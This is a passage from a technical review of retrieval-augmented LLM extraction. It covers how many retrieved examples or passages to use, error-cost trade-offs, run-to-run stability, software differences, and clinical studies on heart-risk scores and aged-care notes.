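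A more important gap is that the lowest setting was *k* = 1, so the experiment shows that five entries are better than one, but not how well the model does with none.

### Annotated examples, from three to fifty

The best *k* was often higher when the retrieved items were annotated examples. Ge and colleagues tested 5, 10 and 20 examples on their five biomedical datasets. The table shows GPT-4's results with examples selected by TF-IDF.

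| Dataset | 5 examples: precision / recall | 10 examples: precision / recall | 20 examples: precision / recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC5CDR | 82.31 / 89.76 | 83.81 / 89.67 | 85.41 / 88.98 | 85.88 → 86.64 → 87.16 |
| NCBI Disease | 56.86 / 63.68 | 58.81 / 65.66 | 61.80 / 67.13 | 60.08 → 62.05 → 64.36 |
| MIMIC III | 74.43 / 78.14 | 73.85 / 77.29 | 75.81 / 79.61 | 76.24 → 75.53 → 77.66 |
| Med-Mentions | 27.20 / 62.68 | 28.14 / 71.42 | 28.20 / 77.30 | 37.96 → 40.37 → 41.32 |
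| Reddit-Impacts | 19.71 / 51.25 | 21.53 / 56.25 | 27.72 / 62.20 | 28.47 → 31.14 → 38.35 |

F1 was highest with 20 examples on every dataset, so the best *k* for GPT-4 may be above 20. The extra examples raised precision and slightly lowered recall on BC5CDR, while on Med-Mentions they raised recall by 15 points and barely changed precision. Using similar examples instead of random ones had moved the scores in the same directions.

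Choosing similar examples often helped more than adding more random ones. Five similar examples beat 20 random ones by 4.7 points on BC5CDR, 8.1 on NCBI Disease and 5.3 on MIMIC III, with a much shorter prompt. On the other two datasets, 20 random examples did better.

When the number of examples selected by SBERT rose from 10 to 20, Llama 3-70B's F1 fell by 3.1 to 7.2 points on every dataset except Reddit-Impacts, and precision and recall both fell on all four. Ge and colleagues suggest that the extra examples may be redundant or noisy, or may leave too little room in the prompt, but the cause remains unclear. Noise and length don't explain the decline well, because Llama 3 had a higher F1 with 20 random examples than with 10 on four of the five datasets, even though random examples are less relevant and presumably about as long.

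#### A better search needs fewer examples

*Relation Extraction Capabilities of LLMs on Clinical Text* (Aidynkyzy, Dikenelli and colleagues, 2026) tested 5, 10 and 15 retrieved examples in English and Turkish. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 model, read a sentence from a hospital record and chose one of eight relations between two marked entities, such as a test that reveals a medical problem. The examples were retrieved from 1,500 labelled sentences and the model was tested on 500, with the same sentences in both languages.

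The researchers compared random examples with examples found by three kinds of search. The simplest, KATE, looks for sentences with similar overall meaning. The second compares the pairs of marked entities. The third, their own relation-aware retrieval, compares both the sentences and the entities, using an embedding model trained on the relation labels.

| Language and search method | 5 examples | 10 examples | 15 examples |
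|---|---|---|---|
| English, relation-aware | 0.906 | 0.896 | 0.893 |
| Turkish, relation-aware | 0.870 | 0.888 | 0.880 |
| Turkish, entity pairs | 0.842 | 0.852 | 0.872 |

The scores are F1, but each sentence gets exactly one label, so the study cannot show *k* trading precision for recall.

The best *k* for relation-aware retrieval appears to be 5 in English and 10 in Turkish, but this difference may be due to chance. With 500 test sentences, a score near 0.9 has a margin of error of about ±0.026, which is larger than the changes in the first two rows. The English runs may also have been scored on different numbers of answers. With 500 sentences and one label each, every score should be a multiple of 0.002, but the unrounded scores for 10 and 15 examples, 0.8955 and 0.8934, are not.

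The weaker search methods gained more from extra examples. In Turkish, KATE's score rose from 0.816 with five examples to 0.866 with 15, which cut its gap to relation-aware retrieval from 5.4 points to 1.4. Weaker methods rank some of the most useful examples further down the list, so a larger *k* helps to include them. Random examples scored lowest at every *k*, so adding more did not make up for having no search.

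#### Thirty examples for a large schema

Karim and Uzuner tried 3, 5, 10, 20, 30 and 50 examples for their nursing schema. They report that GPT-5.2 did best with 30 and that using more made only a marginal difference. They do not give the score for each number of examples, so it is unclear how much better 30 was than five.

A high *k* makes sense for a schema with 193 possible observations. A training transcript contains about 14 of them on average, so five transcripts can show the model at most about 70. Thirty transcripts contain about 410 labelled observations, enough to show many of the rarer types, even though common types account for much of the total. At *k* = 50, however, the prompt includes 41% of the store, so the search does very little selection.

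### Why the best *k* depends on what the search returns

The same *k* can add very different amounts of text in different studies because retrieved items vary in length. The sample definitions in the aged-care study are about 30 words each, so five of them add roughly 150 words to the prompt. Thirty nursing transcripts add nearly 6,000 words, not counting their gold observations. In some studies that retrieve source passages, a single chunk has around 500 tokens.

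The useful number of items also depends on their purpose. A reference entry usually explains one label or term, so the number needed depends on how many the text involves. Once the prompt covers them all, more entries add little and may do harm, since Xi and colleagues found that more than two disease definitions often made results worse. In code mapping, extra candidates are included only in case the search ranks the right code too low, so a better search can use a smaller *k*.

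One annotated example can cover several labels. The best *k* tends to grow with the number of labels and the variety of the texts, until the store has no more good matches. Other material in the prompt can reduce the need for examples. Vithanage and colleagues also varied the number of fixed examples from one to five and found no significant difference, perhaps because the definitions already explained the labels.

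When the retrieved items are source passages, the right *k* depends on how widely the answers are spread through the source. One passage may be enough to establish that a patient abuses alcohol, while a list of Harry Potter's friends may need hundreds. Extra passages are also riskier than extra definitions. An old medication list contains real drug names that look like correct answers, while a definition of diabetes contains no facts about the patient.

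### Evidence from question answering

Most published results on the number of source passages (*k*) come from question answering. They show how models handle extra text, but they cannot establish the right *k* for extraction.

In *RAGGED*, Hsia, Shaikh and colleagues (2024) varied the number of retrieved items (*k*) from 1 to 50 for eight models, using two sets of general questions and one of biomedical questions. GPT-3.5 and two models from Google's FLAN family generally improved until *k* reached 10 or more and then levelled off, while four Llama models and Claude Haiku peaked below *k* = 5 and then declined.

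Maximum prompt length did not explain the split. Claude Haiku had by far the largest limit, 200,000 tokens, yet it did best with one passage or none. By *k* = 5, its score on one dataset had fallen below its score without retrieval, even when the retrieved passages included the one with the answer. The FLAN models accepted only 2,000 tokens but still benefited from retrieval.

A revised version, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025, adds metrics for stability (how steady a system's performance is as *k* changes) and scalability (how far it benefits from retrieving more items). Hsia, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) conclude that both depend mainly on how well the model ignores irrelevant text. Changing the search method, the reranking or the prompt affected the scores but did not fundamentally alter the pattern. The models in the first version are all old, so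 the lasting lesson is that a *k* tuned for one model may be wrong for its replacement.

#### Precision can fall before recall does

*Toward Optimal Search and Retrieval for RAG* (Leto, Bhati and colleagues, 2024) provides a curve with confidence intervals, which make it easier to tell a plateau from a decline. Mistral-7B answered ambiguous questions from retrieved documents and cited its sources. Citation precision is the share of citations needed to support the model's statements.

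| *k* | Relevant documents retrieved (%) | Correct answers included (%) | 95% interval | Citation precision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.3 | 30.7 | 28.8 to 32.7 | 63.7 |
| 5 | 28.4 | 37.6 | 35.4 to 39.6 | 59.0 |
| 10 | 38.7 | 38.7 | 36.6 to 41.0 | 53.9 |
| 20 | 49.0 | 38.1 | 36.0 to 40.4 | 47.4 |
| 100 | 69.2 | 32.8 | 30.6 to 34.9 | 24.0 |

The share of correct answers was level between *k* = 5 and *k* = 20 and clearly lower at *k* = 100. Citation precision peaked at *k* = 2 and fell steadily between 5 and 20, with many more unnecessary citations at 20 than at 5. A team that measured only correct answers would consider 5 and 20 equally good. Unnecessary citations differ from false items in extraction, but extra passages could plausibly affect both in the same way.

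#### Declines with technical causes

Truncation, rather than distraction, may explain some declines. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Muthyam, 2026) tested 500 questions with *k* from 2 to 5. The share of questions for which the search found the right source rose steadily from 72.6% to 83.4%, but F1 peaked at 0.540 with three chunks and fell to 0.426 with five. The model, the small and old FLAN-T5-base, could read only 512 tokens, and the average input had grown from 341 tokens to 470. Muthyam mentions truncation as a possible cause. The prompt put the question after the chunks, so truncation might have removed the question itself.

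In *Frustratingly Simple Retrieval Improves Challenging, Reasoning-Intensive Benchmarks* (2025), performance on two datasets fell sharply beyond *k* = 10 because the model began to return blank outputs. In extraction, a blank output looks the same as the correct output for a text with nothing to extract. It lowers recall without adding false positives, so a team could mistake the fault for caution by the model. Without this fault, scores may keep rising. In *ParallelSearch* (2025), a system trained to answer questions that require several facts improved from *k* = 1 to *k* = 10, although the gains shrank after 5.

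### Retrieved answers that the model leaves out

Another question-answering study, *Is GraphRAG Needed?* (Chen, Razkenari and colleagues, 2026), is closer to extraction because many of its questions have several correct answers. It used a medical database of 129,000 entities, such as diseases and drugs, and the links between them. GraphRAG follows such links as well as searching text. In the setup the study analysed most closely, the search retrieved 83.5% of the correct entities, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet included only 47.9% in its answers. The model therefore used 57.4% of the correct entities in its prompts. The prompts contained 538 entities on average.

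The model was much more likely to include an entity that appeared early in the retrieved list:

| Rank in the retrieved list | Correct entities in the prompts | Included in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 97.9% |
| 2 | 29 | 69.0% |
| 3 | 20 | 80.0% |
| 4 to 5 | 26 | 61.5% |
| 6 to 10 | 46 | 43.5% |
| 11 to 20 | 41 | 29.3% |
| 21 to 50 | 8 | 62.5% |
| Over 50 | 19 | 0% |

This pattern could arise because models neglect text further down the prompt, or because the search ranks entities by relevance and those at the top are the most obvious answers. For a question about swollen gums, Claude included "periodontitis" from rank 7 but skipped three more specialized forms of it at ranks 4 to 6. Shuffling the list would separate the effect of position from that of relevance.

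The wording of the question also mattered. One question asked for "an" experimental drug for high blood pressure. The search retrieved all 14 correct drugs, but Claude named only one, although several others appeared near the start of the prompt. An extraction prompt that asks for every item should avoid this problem. Chen and colleagues also tested an agent that ran its own searches and was told to return a ranked list of relevant entities instead of answering the question directly. Its searches found almost the same share of correct entities, 83.8%, but it included 77.4% in its output. The two systems differed in other ways, but the instructions may account for much of the gap.

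More retrieval did not raise recall in either system. In the GraphRAG setup, following more links raised retrieval coverage from 77.5% to 83.5%, while recall went from 48.2% to 47.9%. For the agent, one change in search strategy increased the number of documents in the final prompt from 87 to 219 and coverage from 86.0% to 94.4%, but recall stayed at about 71%. Both models used a smaller share of what the search had found, which cancelled out the gain in coverage. A plateau in recall can therefore mean either that the search has stopped finding new evidence or that the model is failing to use the evidence already found, and measuring coverage at each *k* shows which.

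### Choosing *k* when errors have different costs

*The 99% Success Paradox* (2026) describes the usual industry practice as trying several values of *k* and comparing precision and recall. Coverage never falls as *k* grows, so choosing *k* by coverage alone would always favour the largest value.

F1 has a less obvious bias. Adding items to the output raises F1 whenever the share of correct items among them is more than half the current F1. If F1 is 0.38, additions that are only 20% correct still improve it. To match the needs of the people who use the output, a team can set its own costs for a missed item and a false one and choose the *k* with the lowest total:

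$$\text{Cost}(k) = c_{\text{miss}} \times FN(k) + c_{\text{false}} \times FP(k)$$

The table below shows GPT-4's errors on Med-Mentions per 100 gold items, calculated from the precision and recall that Ge and colleagues report. The last three columns give the weighted total of errors, counting each false item as 1 and each missed item as 1, 2 or 3.

| *k* | Missed | False | Missed item costs 1 | Missed item costs 2 | Missed item costs 3 |
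|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 37.3 | 167.8 | 205.1 | 242.4 | 279.7 |
| 10 | 28.6 | 182.4 | 211.0 | 239.6 | 268.2 |
| 20 | 22.7 | 196.8 | 219.5 | 242.2 | 264.9 |

F1 is highest with 20 retrieved examples, but five is the best setting if missed and false items are penalised equally. If a missed item counts twice as much as a false one, the three settings are nearly tied, and if it counts three times as much, 20 is best. In general, extra output improves the result when its share of correct items exceeds $c_{\text{false}}/(c_{\text{miss}}+c_{\text{false}})$, where $c_{\text{miss}}$ and $c_{\text{false}}$ are the penalties for a missed and a false item. This threshold is 50% when the penalties are equal and 25% when a missed item counts three times as much.

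A project can choose *k* as follows:

1. Divide the labelled texts into three parts: a store for the search, a tuning set and a final test set. Keep all the texts about one patient or product in the same part, and remove near-copies. If the search covers definitions or codes, build that store without using the other two parts.
2. Set the costs by asking users how many false items they would be willing to check to avoid missing one real item. The answer may differ between fields. A missed drug allergy is worse than a missed appointment date.
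3. Run the tuning set with *k* = 0, 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 and so on, keeping the model, prompt and search the same. The run with *k* = 0 shows whether retrieval helps at all. If the search returns annotated examples, run the same numbers of random examples too.
4. At each *k*, record missed items, false items, coverage, blank or invalid outputs, and prompts that exceed the length limit. Fix technical faults before comparing scores.
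5. Calculate the cost at each *k* and estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole texts many times, since errors within one text tend to occur together.
6. Choose the smallest *k* whose cost is close to the lowest. The team should decide in advance how close is close enough, because on a small tuning set a lack of statistical significance can hide a large difference.
7. Run the chosen *k* once on the final test set. Repeat the tuning whenever the model, the search method or the store changes substantially.

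If coverage keeps rising with *k* but recall does not, the model is not using what the search finds. The team could then ask the model more explicitly for every item, or split the retrieved text over several prompts. If coverage levels off well below 100%, the team needs a better search or a more complete store.

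## Tests of stability across runs, examples and software

Choosing *k* on a tuning set assumes that the same setup would score about the same on a second run. It often does, even when many of the extracted items change. Suppose one run on the kidney sentence outputs "acute renal failure" and "cisplatin", and the next outputs "acute renal failure" and "gentamicin". Each run finds two of the three gold entities and adds nothing false, so both have an F1 of 0.80, but they share only one item.

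In *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026), GPT-5.4 screened 1,131 records for a literature review twice under the same conditions. The first run kept 261 of the 316 eligible records and the second kept 262, yet the runs disagreed on 94 records, 29 of them eligible. A similar or higher F1 therefore does not show that the output is stable.

### Measuring four kinds of instability

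Jaccard similarity measures how far two sets of items, *A* and *B*, agree. It divides the number of items in both sets by the number in either:

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

For the two runs on the kidney sentence, it is 1/3. The table gives a measure for each source of instability, with invented numbers.

| What changes | Measure | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Only the run | Jaccard similarity between outputs | 1 shared item out of 3: 0.33 |
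| The choice of examples | Range or standard deviation of F1 | F1 of 0.70, 0.74 and 0.78: range 0.08, standard deviation 0.04 |
| The order of retrieved items | Similarity between shuffled runs, compared with repeats in a fixed order | 0.80 shuffled, 0.90 in a fixed order: shuffling costs 0.10 |
| The retriever or software | Share of retrieved items that stay the same, and change in F1 | 4 of 5 items stay: 0.80 |

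The last three tests also need plain repeats, because some of the change would have occurred anyway.

Empty fields can inflate the measured agreement between runs. In *Large Language Models can extract morphological data from taxonomic descriptions*, ChatGPT-4o filled in a table of plant traits twice. The two runs agreed on 78.9% of the cells that had data in at least one run. Including the cells that were empty both times would raise this to 87.9%.

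Cohen's kappa and related statistics, which correct for chance agreement, can be misleadingly low when most answers match. In *Comparative assessment of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4 for structured ultrasound reporting*, GPT-4 assessed ultrasound reports three times. All three answers matched for 84.2% of the structured reports, but kappa was −0.005. Nearly every answer fell into one category, so the agreement expected by chance was about as high as the agreement observed.

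### Why output varies at temperature zero

The temperature setting controls how often an LLM picks a token other than the most probable one. At zero, the LLM always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt should give the same output. In practice, the probabilities vary slightly between runs. Computers round intermediate results, so the order of additions affects the last digits. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6.

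A hosted model processes many users' requests in batches, and the batch size can change the order in which numbers are added, which can slightly change the result. If two candidate tokens have nearly equal scores, this small difference can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the answer then continues from a different word. *RECAST* (2026) lists hosted services and batched processing among the causes of differences between runs, and adds that in a system with several rounds of search, one changed decision can alter later rounds.

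*From Document Silos to Process Intelligence* (2026) reports repeated extractions from a single document, which found 94 and 91 entities at a temperature of 0.2, and 83 and 86 at zero.

Setting a random seed doesn't reliably make the output of hosted models repeatable, according to *A review for navigating the trade-offs*. It can work when a team controls the model. In *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews*, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 gave identical predictions in three runs with fixed seeds, while the predictions of Gemini 2.0 Flash, which did not allow a seed, varied slightly.

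### How much repeated extractions differ

In *From Judgments to Issues*, Piccioli, Santin and colleagues (2026) compared the variation between runs with the disagreement between human experts. They ran DeepSeek V3 twice on 50 Italian tax judgments, at temperature zero and with the same seed. The model had to list the legal issues each court decided and the laws and cases the court relied on. The runs found 78 and 83 issues, with 63 in common, a Jaccard similarity of 0.64. The table shows agreement as F1, treating one list as the gold annotation for the other.

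| Comparison | Issues | Citations |
|---|---|---|
| Two experts | 88.1 | 97.1 |
| Model and an expert | 72.7 to 83.6 | 73.8 to 74.8 |
| Two runs of the model | 78.3 | 73.2 |

The model's runs agreed with each other about as well as they agreed with the experts, which suggests that much of its apparent error may be random. The comparison somewhat understates agreement between runs on citations, because different runs invent different citations and the comparison used the raw output, before a filter removed citations that were not in the judgment.

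Other tasks are much more stable. In *Text mining methods for automated data extraction from health technology assessment reports*, a rerun changed only 19 of 840 values, five of them trivially. Stability seems to depend heavily on whether the source paper contains the information. *ChatGPT-4o can serve as the second rater for data extraction* reports 98.2% agreement between two runs when it did, but 77.2% when it did not. If two runs disagree about a value that the source paper doesn't report, at least one of them has hallucinated.

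A few runs fail completely. In *Every Edge Needs a Quote* (2026), three identical calls on one web page returned 1, 39 and 2 relations. Tan, D'Souza and Auer (2026), in *Diagnosing the Limits of Large Language Models for Structured Scientific Evidence Extraction*, ran four open-weight models three times each on research papers. The standard deviation of F1 was usually below three points, but it was 31.8 for MiniMax-M2.5 when the model had to match study populations with their sizes or locations across many papers in one prompt. With three runs, a standard deviation that large means the best and worst scores were at least 55 points apart, so a single run could be very misleading about the model's performance on this task.

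### Repeating runs with and without retrieval

Very few studies repeat the same extraction with and without retrieval. The closest is *Automated Standardization of Legacy Biomedical Metadata Using an Ontology-Constrained LLM Agent* (2026), in which an LLM cleaned up old descriptions of biomedical data. One version could search ontologies (structured lists of standard terms) for valid values. The table shows how often three runs gave the same answer across 28,257 fields in 839 records.

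| Fields | Without search (%) | With search (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 88.4 | 93.5 |
| Those not tied to an ontology | 94.9 | 92.2 |

The whole gain in stability came from fields that require a standard term, where a search reduces many possible wordings to a few valid ones. In the other fields, the version with search was slightly less stable. That version also applied a template's vocabulary rules, so the search alone may not explain the whole gain.

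Results from question answering are mixed. *Graph retrieval augmented large language models* reports that retrieval made answers about rare diseases more consistent over five repeats. In *Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026), agreement over three runs was already above 99% without retrieval, and adding retrieval changed almost nothing.

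Retrieval can also add instability if the LLM decides what to search for. *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation* (Gupta, Bhatia and Li, 2026) ran such a system ten times on each of 739 questions about software products. The system found the right page at least once for 69.4% of the questions, but in all ten runs for only 50.9%. About a quarter of all pairs of answers to the same question differed in meaning. In 43.9% of these pairs, the runs first diverged in how they searched, most often in the number of searches they started with. In 18.0%, the retrieval steps matched and only the final text differed.

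*Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) found that reworded questions often brought back different documents. Holding the documents fixed made the answers more consistent, but some variation remained. An extraction pipeline has a similar weakness if it searches for phrases that the LLM picks out. One run may look up "acute renal failure" and the next "renal failure", and get different candidates.

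#### Stable answers that are wrong

Rerunning a model exposes only errors that vary between runs, so it can't reveal a guideline that the model misreads the same way every time. In the study by Groza and colleagues, rerunning GPT-4 without retrieval exposed errors fairly well, because wrong codes changed between runs far more often than correct ones.

A fixed list of candidates could make disagreement between runs a weaker warning sign of errors. If the search misses the right code, the model gets the same wrong candidates in every run and may choose the nearest one each time. The team would then see high agreement on a wrong code. This risk is plausible, but the studies described here did not test it.

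Comparing outputs from different models catches some errors that repeated runs of one model miss. In *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (2026), a majority vote over five runs of one model reached 89.2% agreement on the benchmark, while a vote over five runs spread across different models reached 93.3%.

### How much the draw of examples matters

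The appendix to Ge and colleagues' study lists the score for each of four random draws of examples, which shows how much the score depends on the examples drawn. The table gives GPT-4's lowest and highest F1.

| Dataset | 5 random examples | 20 random examples | 20 similar examples (TF-IDF) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BC5CDR | 75.3 to 80.3 | 80.3 to 81.6 | 87.2 |
| NCBI Disease | 41.9 to 50.3 | 45.1 to 56.5 | 64.4 |
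| MIMIC III | 62.0 to 66.7 | 70.1 to 72.4 | 77.7 |
| Med-Mentions | 35.9 to 39.4 | 35.4 to 40.5 | 41.3 |
| Reddit-Impacts | 24.7 to 33.2 | 36.7 to 38.6 | 38.4 |

With 20 examples on NCBI Disease, a study that used only one random draw could have reported a gain from choosing similar examples of anywhere from 7.9 to 19.2 points. On Reddit-Impacts, the best random draws beat the similar examples. Using more examples reduced the spread in scores on three datasets but increased it on NCBI Disease and Med-Mentions.

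The published confidence intervals do not cover the risk of drawing a poor set of examples. Ge and colleagues calculated them by resampling, which mainly shows how much a score depends on the test data. For 20 random examples on NCBI Disease, the interval is 50.3 to 58.8, but one of the four draws scored 45.1.

Some of the spread also comes from variation between runs, because both models ran at nonzero temperatures (0.2 for GPT-4 and 0.5 for Llama 3). Running each draw several times would separate this variation from differences between draws. The paper gives only one score for each search method, so it can't show whether similar examples made the output more stable as well as more accurate.

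### What a fixed search depends on

A fixed search returns the same examples for the same input, which removes the variation that comes from picking examples at random. Wang, Tallent and colleagues (2025), in *On The Reproducibility Limitations of RAG Systems*, rebuilt and searched indexes five times with the same random seeds and got identical results every time, even with approximate methods, which trade some accuracy for speed.

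The output depends on what is in the index. When Wang, Tallent and colleagues added 1,980 documents to a store of 7,920, about 20% of the top 50 results changed. The new documents made up 20% of the enlarged store, so this is roughly the share expected if they were as relevant as the old ones. At *k* = 5, the same rate would put about one new example in each prompt.

Changing the embedding model had a larger effect. Any two of the three models tested shared only 43% to 54% of their top 50 results. These tests used general web-search data, but a hospital that adds corrected records to its store every week would face the same problem. It could not reproduce January's output in June without a copy of January's index, even if the LLM were perfectly stable.

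### The order of retrieved items

Switching embedding models also changes the order of the retrieved items. Wang, Tallent and colleagues measured this with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two lists rank their shared items identically and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated. Tau was 1 after they added documents to the store, but 0.32 to 0.38 between embedding models.

Few studies have tested how much order alone affects extraction. Vithanage and colleagues kept the order fixed in their aged-care experiments, but cite a medical study in which the position of the most relevant document affected output quality. The effect probably varies by model. In *How Good Are LLMs at Processing Tool Outputs?*, moving the relevant record changed GPT-4o's performance far less than Mistral-large's.

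Cuconasu and colleagues found that average accuracy in question answering was as high with shuffled passages as with carefully arranged ones. That average could stay the same even if many individual answers changed. Shuffling the passages and comparing the outputs with each other would detect such changes without gold annotation.

### Replacing LangChain with LlamaIndex

LangChain and LlamaIndex are software libraries that connect a search to an LLM. Vithanage and colleagues built their aged-care system with each and found that LlamaIndex did significantly worse. The table shows how much lower each score was with LlamaIndex.

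| Fixed examples in the prompt | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 20% | 18% | 13% |
| 3 | 47% | 33% | 33% | 34% |
| 5 | 12% | 17% | 17% | 13% |

They offer three explanations: LangChain splits text at more natural points, its retrieval chain keeps the results closer to the query, and it gives more control over the layout of the prompt. The experiment did not test any of these separately. Text splitting and retrieval should work the same way however many fixed examples the prompt contains, so they cannot easily explain why the loss in accuracy was about four times as large with three examples as with none or five. Prompt layout could interact with the examples, but it is hard to see why it would cause a much larger loss with three than with five. A fault in the three-example setup seems at least as likely.

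Another reason to doubt that splitting was the cause is that the sample entries in the knowledge file are only about 30 words long, so there is little to split. One library may instead have stored each entry separately while the other packed several into a chunk, in which case the same *k* would have returned different amounts of text.

The comparison was also uneven, because LangChain used separators customized for clinical text while LlamaIndex used its default splitter. Vithanage and colleagues left other settings, including chunk size and temperature, at their defaults, which may differ between the libraries. The result is good evidence that changing software can ruin a working system, but weak evidence that LangChain is the better library.

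Swapping one part at a time would help find the cause. The researchers could put the entries that LlamaIndex retrieved into LangChain's prompt, and the reverse. The cause would be the search if the loss followed the entries, or the layout if it followed the prompt. Saving the complete prompts from both systems might reveal the problem sooner. For systems in regular use, Chen and colleagues recommend recording the versions of the model, prompt, schema and retrieval store with every run, and rerunning a saved set of texts before releasing any change.

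## Studies on routine clinical records

Many of the experiments so far used research abstracts, synthetic transcripts or single sentences. A hospital's own records are longer and messier. Retrieval is only one way to extract more from them. Experts can also write detailed instructions for the model, or the hospital can train a small model on its own notes. CLEAR did well on real notes from Stanford, but that test compared only ways of choosing the text that the model reads.

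### Heart-risk scores in Berlin

*Development of an LLM pipeline exceeding physician-documented cardiovascular risk scores* (Roeschl, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2026) compared retrieval with expert-written instructions and with the scores that treating physicians had recorded. It used the German records of 179 patients treated for atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat) and 76 with severe aortic stenosis (a narrowed heart valve). For each patient in the second group, the input was two discharge letters and three examination reports joined into one document.

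Six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, had to produce three scores. CHA₂DS₂-VASc gives points for stroke risk, and HAS-BLED gives points for bleeding risk. EuroSCORE II uses a regression formula to estimate the risk of dying after heart surgery, as a percentage. The study tested three methods:

- Model alone: one prompt contains the whole record and asks for the complete score.
- Retrieval: a short prompt for each item of the score comes with *k* = 5 passages from the medical literature, such as the score's original paper and guidelines. A program then calculates the score from the extracted items.
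- Expert instructions: a prompt for each item contains definitions and extraction rules that clinicians wrote in advance. A program again calculates the score.

Two cardiologists worked out the correct scores from the same records, and a third settled their disagreements. The researchers then sorted the scores into the categories that guide treatment, such as a CHA₂DS₂-VASc score of 2 or more, and measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

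$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. If two sets of categories differ for 10% of patients when chance alone would make them differ for 50%, alpha is 0.80. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The table also shows the root mean squared error (RMSE), which measures the typical size of an error and gives extra weight to large errors. Both columns are averages over the three scores and, for the first three rows, over the six models.

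| Method | Alpha | RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0.32 | 5.81 |
| Retrieval | 0.39 | 1.85 |
| Expert instructions | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Treating physicians | 0.31 | 1.34 |

Retrieval raised alpha by only 0.07, while expert instructions raised it by 0.46. The physicians' alpha probably understates their performance. They recorded a HAS-BLED score for only 20.1% of the patients with atrial fibrillation, about 36 people, and alpha for those scores was −0.06. Roeschl and colleagues say that the comparison reflects busy routine practice, not the best physicians can do. The physicians had a lower RMSE than the models with retrieval, although that average combines errors in points with errors in percentages.

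#### What else changed along with retrieval

Even the small gain over the models alone may have little to do with extraction, because the other two methods used a program for the arithmetic and the models alone did not. The models could add up points for CHA₂DS₂-VASc, where every model's total matched the items it had listed in more than 97% of cases. But for EuroSCORE II, five of the six models gave a total that matched their own items in at most 15.8% of cases. A program removes these errors even if the model extracts the same items.

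The results for each score fit this explanation. Models with retrieval beat models without it mainly on EuroSCORE II, where the arithmetic was hardest, and did about as well or worse on the other two. Roeschl and colleagues also attribute the EuroSCORE II gain to the calculation step.

The retrieval method also used one prompt per item instead of one per score, which could itself improve or worsen results. Some models received the passages in the prompt, while others could call the search as a tool, so retrieval differed somewhat between models.

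To check the models' arithmetic, the researchers recalculated each score from the items the model had listed. Comparing these recalculated scores with the cardiologists' scores would provide part of a fairer baseline, because it would exclude the models' arithmetic errors. A further run with one prompt per item and no retrieved passages would show what the passages contribute.

#### Two meanings of hypertension

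Retrieving passages from the literature did reduce one kind of extraction error, on the hypertension item of HAS-BLED. This score gives a point for hypertension only if systolic blood pressure is above 160 mmHg. Without retrieval, the models often gave the point to patients whose blood pressure was well controlled, because they used the ordinary medical meaning of "hypertension". CHA₂DS₂-VASc does count treated hypertension, so the same patient can correctly get the point in that score but not in HAS-BLED.

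This question can't be answered from the record because the rule is in the score's original paper, but a reference entry should supply it. On some other items, however, accuracy fell with retrieval. Roeschl and colleagues suggest that longer prompts and partly irrelevant passages contributed to the drop, but they did not test either explanation.

Small differences in accuracy per item matter because a score combines many items. On HAS-BLED, the models alone got 93.0% of items right on average, compared with 99.3% with expert instructions. If errors on its nine items were independent, the whole score would be right for about 52% of patients without the instructions and 94% with them.

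### Expert-written instructions as an alternative

Retrieval and expert instructions both used one prompt per item and the same final calculation, so the gap between 0.39 and 0.78 must come mostly from extraction. The gap doesn't measure the effect of better wording alone, because only the expert prompts asked for extra variables, such as the latest HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar. The program could then give a patient the point for diabetes even if the discharge letter never mentioned the diagnosis.

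The experts may also have known better how the cardiologists would judge the records. The cardiologists followed conventions such as reading "moderately impaired" heart function as an ejection fraction of 35%, and treating missing laboratory values as normal. A search of published papers is unlikely to return such local rules. If the instructions contained them, the expert method had an advantage similar to having annotated examples from the test dataset. Roeschl and colleagues acknowledge that the prompts may be partly adapted to local documentation habits, and they do not describe using a separate group of patients to develop the prompts. The gap could be smaller at another hospital.

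The general finding is still plausible, because hand-written rules also gave higher recall than retrieval in Tao and colleagues' study of HIV papers. An expert can explain what a score means, as a paper or guideline does, but also where clinicians write the information and what to do when they leave it out.

Even with good instructions, accuracy was comparatively low for some items, such as NYHA class, which rates how much heart disease limits daily activity. The cardiologists also agreed least on items of this kind, so some of the answers counted as errors may be reasonable differences of opinion.

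In an exploratory analysis of 142 patients, the expert method with DeepSeek-R1 correctly identified 11 who should have been advised to start blood thinners and two who might not need them. It missed two others whom the physicians had also missed. These findings are useful, but they support the expert method rather than retrieval.

Writing instructions works best for a short, fixed schema. Someone has to write a prompt for every item and revise it when the item's definition changes, which is feasible for three risk scores but not for a vocabulary the size of SNOMED CT. A system can also combine the two approaches by storing expert instructions and retrieving those that apply. AAS-RAIL used a similar method, but with instructions written by an LLM.

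### Nursing notes from Australian aged care

Alkhalaf, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Applying generative AI with retrieval augmented generation*, tested Llama 2 13B, a model that is now of historical interest, on records from 40 aged-care homes. The study had two tasks with different results:

| Task | Notes | Accuracy without retrieval | Effect of retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarize nutritional status | 25 | 93.25% | Rose to 99.25% |
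| Extract risk factors for malnutrition | 1,399 | 90% | No further improvement |

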